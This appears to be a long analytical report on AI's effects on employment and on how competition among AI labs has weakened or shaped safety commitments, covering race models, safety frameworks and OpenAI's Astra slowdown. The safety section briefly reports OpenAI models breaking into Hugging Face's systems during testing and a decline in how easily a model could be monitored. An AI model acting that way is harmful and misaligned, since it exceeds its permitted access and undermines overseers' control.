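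When OpenAI launched Frontier, its examples included a manufacturer that cut a six-week production planning job to one day and another company whose engineers found the cause of failed hardware tests in minutes instead of four hours. OpenAI named neither company and didn't report whether either needed fewer people once the work got faster. It also reported that 75% of workers at companies using AI had done tasks they couldn't do before. If that's accurate, much of what customers buy is extra work that no employee was previously paid to do.

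Even if every dollar spent on Claude replaced five dollars' worth of human work, Anthropic's $81 billion a year would replace only about $400 billion, or 1% of the $40 trillion. An effect of that size would be hard to find in national employment figures, even if it were concentrated in a few occupations such as programming. So investors can learn little from the lack of obvious mass layoffs about whether agents can replace workers, and fast-growing sales don't show that they already do. Nolan's September newsletter also reported that business spending on AI was falling, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's growth unless prices were dropping or spending was shifting between suppliers.

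## What has happened to jobs since 2022

US employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of the main studies has found mass job losses from AI. But young people are having more trouble getting a first office job, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Nolan) and that unemployment could reach 10–20%. That same month, his colleague Sholto Douglas said the number of white-collar workers would "very likely" fall within two years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. In February 2026 he predicted that AI would match people at most professional tasks and fully automate most computer work within 12 to 18 months (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft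 AI chief gives it 18 months*). Demis Hassabis expects displacement to take much longer.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 | not due |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% in one to five years | May 2026 to May 2030 | earliest date missed; US rate 4.1% in October |
| Douglas: fewer white-collar workers | May 2027 | US total down about 700,000 since April 2023 |
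| Suleyman: most professional tasks automated | February to August 2027 | not due |
| Hassabis: displacement takes much longer | no fixed date | too early to judge |

The unemployment rate comes from a New York Times report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), which adds that employers created 165,000 jobs that month. About ten million more Americans would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%.

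Douglas looks closest to being right, though perhaps for the wrong reason. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell. But the fall began in April 2023, two years before Douglas spoke and well before agents could do much office work. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

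Suleyman's forecast is mainly about what AI can do, and in July the best agent passed only about 16% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Even if he is right about the technology, employers may take years to reorganise around it. Sam Altman said in August 2026 that his own timelines had been too short because companies and society were adopting AI slowly (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026, *Think people hate AI now?*).

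### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take on or speed up.

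Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations now had 89, when keeping pace would have meant 110:

1 − 89/110 = 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and was much less visible where they use it as an aid. This is what we would expect if AI were taking over the tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

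*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, finds a similar pattern. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young people, because people take longer to find work. Workers in these occupations aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster than others.

Studies that group people by occupation count a would-be programmer who ends up working in a shop as a shop worker. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this problem by rating each college major's exposure to AI based on the jobs its graduates took before ChatGPT. The September version, published by the Census Bureau, estimates that employment among the most exposed graduates initially fell by five percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying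 sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration in summer 2026. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate and looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when many are looking for their first job. Unemployment among these graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted work but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly over time either.

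These results can both be right, because a graduate who settles for a badly paid job isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had been reducing hiring gradually since 2023, their baseline would already include part of the decline.

### Little sign of AI in national figures or in Denmark

Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research group, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk, as its partners explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab measures change with a dissimilarity index:

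*D* = ½ × Σ |share of workers now − share at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rise from 5% to 7%, and nothing else changes. The index is then 2%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The mix always changes somewhat, so the lab compares the pace of change since ChatGPT's release with the pace when computers and the internet arrived, and it has seen no clear break. In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

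The index would barely register the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in that group is therefore at most about 0.6% of all workers. The index also can't show that companies are hiring older people for the same occupation. Friedman argues more broadly in *AI and jobs* that such tools miss changes to the work itself.

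Unlike the American studies, a Danish study recorded which workers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, law and programming, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024, the average difference in earnings or hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out a difference above 2%. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

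Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young people in exposed Danish occupations, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that had encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the American decline. However, the data end before the main office agents came out, and the comparison misses AI's effects on workplaces that hadn't adopted it. If one of those workplaces stopped hiring trainees because it expected to automate their work the next year, the drop in hiring would wrongly count as evidence that AI wasn't responsible.

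### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Central banks began raising interest rates sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations barely changed, staying at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing after rates had started to fall. Their measure of sensitivity relies on older data, mostly from goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher rates affect office jobs.

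The pandemic explains more. Occupations exposed to AI grew unusually fast in 2020, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth had gained 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 reversed the gain from the boom, but the other 17 or so took it below its pre-pandemic position, which the end of a hiring boom alone wouldn't do.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs partly compares graduates with non-graduates. Adjusting for education cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, or to a statistically insignificant 6 in another version of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect they are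 trying to measure.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap for young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, a result compatible with no gap. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

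Another possible cause is remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Fairlie and Wu also found some link with remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young people even in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

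The St. Louis Fed attributes about a third of the recent rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. This differs from automation because employers who want trainees with machine learning experience still want to hire people.

Output data could help distinguish these explanations. If AI is replacing beginners, companies that adopt agents should hire fewer beginners but produce at least as much as before. If demand is weak, output should fall along with hiring. French figures fit the first explanation. Employment of people under 30 in information technology fell by 7.4% in the year to late 2025 while the sector's output kept growing, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. But this could also have happened because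 senior staff became more productive, with or without AI.

A better test would be an experiment in which a large employer gives agents to half of its offices, chosen at random, and compares how many beginners each half hires over the next two years. Lower interest rates would be a cruder test. If they revive hiring of young programmers as much as hiring of young electricians, AI was probably not the main obstacle. The gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is also worth watching. It narrowed from 40% in July 2026 to 29% in September, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). AI didn't get worse over those two months, so something else was affecting the gap.

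### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers cited AI in about 55,000 announced job cuts in 2025, and in 116,175 in the first eight months of 2026. The second figure is about 22% of all announced cuts, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, which takes its numbers from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The consultancy relies on the reasons employers give, and employers have an incentive to cite AI because investors tend to prefer a company that is automating to one that hired too many people. Altman, whose company sells AI, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, Clubic reports.

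The payments company Block made the boldest claim that month. It announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams to do more. He may be right, but overhiring could explain much of the cut. Block had grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and even after the cut it would be larger than before the pandemic. To show that AI was the cause, Block would have to publish which tasks agents had taken over and how many people used to do them.

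In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing and that managers had to help answer them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

The Swedish lender Klarna claimed in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. By mid-2025 it was recruiting people again because of concerns about quality. Business Today reports that Meta scaled back a plan for much smaller teams supported by AI after worries about reliability and security, as well as resistance from employees. These reversals show that an announcement is poor evidence that an agent can do the job, though they don't show that automation will fail with later models.

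Goldman Sachs estimates that since 2025, people who lost jobs exposed to AI have searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*. The difference was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Older workers may therefore be safer from AI only while they keep their current jobs. The survey had no question about why people lost their jobs, so the bank inferred AI's role from the occupation, the industry and whether the employer had abolished the position.

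### When agents do 60% of the job

When agents do 60% of the work at a bookkeeping firm, each bookkeeper can serve two and a half times as many clients. The number of bookkeepers the firm needs then depends on how many more clients it can attract.

Take a firm with 100 bookkeepers that charges €100 per client a month, nearly all of it for wages. Agents now do 60% of the work for €5, and people do the rest for €40. If competition forces the firm to pass on the saving, its price falls to €45. The number of bookkeepers it needs is

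100 × 0.4 × 0.45^(−*e*)

where *e*, the price elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%.

| Elasticity *e* | Clients, if there were 100 before | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 149 | 60 |
| 1 | 222 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 331 | 133 |

Employment rises if *e* is above about 1.15. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they are, so the staff who prepare them are at risk. But many small businesses do their own books because they can't afford help, and some would pay €45 a month for it.

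Economists disagree about how AI affects demand for their own profession. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that about 35 staff did there. Casey Mulligan, who also worked at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices increased demand for economists, EconoTimes reports.

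Pay depends on which tasks remain. If the remaining 40% is settling disputes and spotting fraud, only experienced bookkeepers can do it, and employers will compete for them. If that raises wages by half, the price becomes €65, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the firm needs only 76 bookkeepers instead of 133. Wages fall if the remaining work is scanning paper receipts, because almost anyone can do it. So far there is little sign of wages rising or falling on a large scale for these reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay hardly diverged. An analysis by the job site Indeed, cited by Business Today, found that advertised pay rose 5.7% more in exposed jobs than in others after ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% more after adjusting for job title and seniority.

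Checking the agents' work also takes time. If it adds another 10% to what people have to do, each bookkeeper can serve only twice as many clients as before, and the firm has to double its business to keep everyone.

Automating the easier 60% creates a longer-term problem, because beginners learn the rest by doing the easier part. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist quoted by EconoTimes, asked where senior people will come from if junior jobs disappear. A firm can hire experienced staff from its competitors, but that stops working once no firm trains beginners.

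### When nothing remains

As agents take over more of the work, the bookkeeping firm needs more clients to keep its staff. If people still do 10% of the work, it needs ten times as many clients, and at 1% it needs a hundred times as many. If agents do all the work, more demand for bookkeeping doesn't create any bookkeeping jobs.

Bookkeepers could still find other work, as farm workers did when machines replaced them. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment. He expects many unpleasant changes, mostly within jobs, spread over years and probably decades. He also thinks that people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra production would be for. That is a fair objection, but the production could go to more data centres, or to luxuries for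 their owners.

The harder case is an AI that can also do whatever jobs the bookkeepers move to. People could still find paid work while computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either €200 of scientific research or ten hours' worth of bookkeeping. Nobody will use it for bookkeeping unless that also brings in €200, so a human bookkeeper can charge up to €20 an hour. If the labs build so much capacity that another hour of computing is worth only €20, the most a bookkeeper can charge falls to €2 an hour, which is too little to live on. The exceptions are jobs where the customer wants a person, such as some kinds of care, and nobody knows how many people those could employ.

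### What the labs propose for displaced workers

Lab leaders mostly propose sharing the money. Altman suggested in 2021 that large companies should give 2.5% of their value each year, in shares, to a fund that pays every adult. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models. Musk talks of a "universal high income".

These taxes would raise little at AI companies' current size. In late October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. Three per cent of that would replace the wages of about 49,000 of the 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks in the United States. Altman's levy on a company worth $1.5 trillion would raise about $140 a year per American adult. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 40 times Anthropic's revenue. The proposals make sense only if AI companies eventually earn much of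 what workers earn now, and by then the companies might be powerful enough to resist the tax.

Altman helped fund a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group that received $50 a month, which is some evidence that people don't stop working when they get cash. But the participants could still look for work, so the trial can't show how people would live if there were no jobs.

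Jackson and colleagues call most of the industry's proposals vague and expect workers to suffer long before any proposal is seriously considered. They quote Bill Gates, who sees no plan for the transition. He wants to tax robot labour and AI use, and to reserve some jobs for people.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, objects to relying on cash at all. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. His plan suits partial automation well, since there is plenty of useful work that agents can't do. It would also help people whom existing support misses, such as graduates who have never been hired. They usually get no unemployment benefit because Americans generally qualify through past earnings.

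## How competition changed safety commitments, 2018 to 2026

AI labs competing for money now spent on wages have good reason to finish first, and safety work takes time. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because competitors might not pause too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do.

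### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster.

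In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and neither team can do better by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium).

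The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept complete safety, there would have been no disaster and each team's expected payoff would have been 0.5, so the race leaves both worse off even by their own selfish standards.

With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium is

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know more. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

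| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and always falls when there is less enmity between them. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can also increase risk, because a team that learns it is weak has to take more risks with safety to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, it keeps a tenth of full safety.

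Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk instead of raising it. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 6, with *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

### Does the model fit AI companies?

In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but customers will pay for some kinds of safety. An accounts department doesn't want an agent that deletes its ledger or pays the wrong supplier. When OpenAI released its Astra model, its research vice president Amelia Glaese said that people have to be able to trust models more as they do more on their own (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But customers mostly pay for protection they benefit from. A filter that stops a stranger from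 designing a virus protects everyone, so the accounts department has no particular reason to pay extra for it. Sales therefore give labs much more reason to make agents reliable than to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt people other than their customers.

The model also has a single finish line, while real labs release one AI model after another and can speed up or slow down at any time. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the most advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows with the gap.

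The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, even without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable because each firm slows down if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't.

Suppose racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing down to keep pace with safety research would reduce their profit growth by 10 percentage points, so they both do better by slowing down together only if racing brings a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. That is a very high risk for everyone else. The firms tolerate it because they count only their own lost profits, and the paper notes that firms which also cared about harm to society would slow down sooner.

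Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the 2013 model on secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so they use information only to decide when to gamble. Labs watch one another continually, so the newer result is probably the better guide, and it supports openness about what labs have built but not released.

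*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. It focuses on *W*, the winner's gain over the loser, which plays the same role as enmity. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. The paper sets the safety level of a country that races at 0.85, so racing is worth at most 0.85, even if it guarantees victory. If two equally matched countries both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 1 − *W*/2. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if *W* is above 0.3. Leaders will race if they believe second place means ruin, but they have much less reason to if they expect to buy or copy the technology a year later.

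People may not weigh the risks this carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback. Players weren't significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind. They hadn't set out to test this, and a player's setback didn't hurt the opponent as a real disaster would. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that labs will slow down just because the danger grows.

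### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 model's terms, keeping this promise would reduce the number of competing teams by one and OpenAI's enmity towards a careful winner to zero.

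The promise had large gaps. OpenAI would decide which projects were safety-conscious and work out the details case by case. In the same document, it wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to race until the promise took effect.

In 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it published in April 2026. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Unlike stepping aside, this remedy lets OpenAI keep competing while it sells access to everyone.

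The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company hasn't clearly repealed it. It is hard to say whether its condition for stepping aside has been met. In January 2026 Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, and Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious. But OpenAI could argue that it is at least as close, and that the commitment applies only when another project is about to get there first. In a close race between several labs, each can make this argument, so none ever has to step aside.

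### Safety frameworks and their clauses on competitors

Anthropic published the first major safety framework, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't get the required safeguards ready in time. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

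OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and added a section on competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

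These conditions rule out excuses like "everyone else is doing it". The reasoning also works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get a virus design from one unguarded model, a second one adds little danger. The reasoning works much less well for models that cause harm on their own. A badly supervised agent at one lab doesn't make one at another lab any safer, and the second agent adds another chance of an accident.

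Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this difference. In the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company wrote that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Its corresponding test for models that can automate AI research doesn't list competitors' models as a consideration. But when protecting a model's weights from theft, it can accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models, even though a low standard shared by all of them would benefit only thieves.

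Anthropic made the biggest change, in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. About the industry-wide measures, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The policy still includes some promises about delay, for models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

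| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
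| The race is close and a competitor is careless | no promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is the situation most people worry about. It is also the most dangerous one in the 2013 model, because a leader with a small lead takes few safety precautions. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't yet faced this situation and was changing the policy in advance.

Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to its tests, which often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold and so made a weak case for asking others to stop. It said some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for one company, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Being open about the change was better than defining future requirements so loosely that Anthropic would always meet them,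 which it could have done.

Critics object that a promise meant to restrain a company under pressure is of little use if the company drops it once the pressure comes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and points out that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for it, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, but many people thought its commitment to pause was binding.

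Safety promises that depend on what other labs do can be reasonable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each can respond if the other doesn't. But such promises only work if a lab can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

### Shorter tests and departing staff

The best evidence that competition has reduced safety work concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. The Decoder also noted the shorter reviews when OpenAI revised its framework a few days later. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is partly convincing, since a program can run thousands of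 known tests overnight. But automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and one GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The new framework also required less testing in some areas. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category it had to test before release and said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had quietly dropped safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some extra training (Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*). Under the framework, such models ordinarily need no new safeguards if the original was below the "High" danger level, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable.

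OpenAI also lost many of the people responsible for long-term safety. In July 2023 it had created a team to work on how to control AI smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and sources told Fortune that the team never received the promised computing power. In April 2025, twelve former employees argued in a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit that restructuring OpenAI would encourage it to cut more corners.

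Google also had a lapse, publishing its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. These cases don't show how much danger the shortcuts caused, since a hurried test can still reach the right answer. Former employees are also more likely to speak up when they are unhappy. But the reports are all consistent with what the race model predicts.

### When labs did slow down

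In August 2026 OpenAI substantially slowed its work. In July, some of its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It stopped Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent safety groups test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

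OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour now took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Glaese told reporters that researchers couldn't continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

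OpenAI then released Astra, first to a limited group, and reserved its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. In late September it pulled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after widespread worries about security (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety commitments, because OpenAI was giving up sales while Anthropic and Google were releasing new models.

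OpenAI's record is still mixed. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting them in August, when Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI also released Astra despite finding what it called a serious decline in how easily people could monitor the model. The slowdown followed a public break-in that brought intense scrutiny, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if only its own staff knew of a danger.

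In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone could buy Fable, which used the same underlying model as Mythos but had strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

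Restricting a release costs a lab some revenue and protects the public from misuse. But it needn't slow the race much, because the lab can still use the model for its own research and train the next one. OpenAI sacrificed speed more directly when it paused training.

### Whether careful labs should lead

The labs' main defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one. Anthropic argues in its policy that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI has similarly argued that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

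This is a good argument against one lab stopping forever, but a weaker reason for joining the race or speeding it up. Suppose a careless lab would cause a disaster 30% of the time if it won, and a careful one 10%. If the careful lab joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if the extra competition makes both labs hurry, and each becomes more than one and a half times as dangerous, the average rises above 30%, which is worse than if the careful lab had stayed out.

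Nobody can measure those numbers, but the history gives reason to doubt the defence. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and after ChatGPT came out, Google merged its two AI groups to compete. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another frontier lab. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country or company that races for its own safety may end up less safe.

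A lead could still be useful if the leading lab uses it to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, so if the leader pauses, the danger stops growing until its competitor catches up. Anthropic promises to do roughly this when it is clearly ahead, but the pause would help for only a month if the next lab is a month behind.

A careful lab can also lead by example, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top", and this has had some success. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and some companies added similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. However, after the frameworks spread, clauses that make safeguards depend on what competitors do spread too, and leading by example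 isn't enough to stop that.

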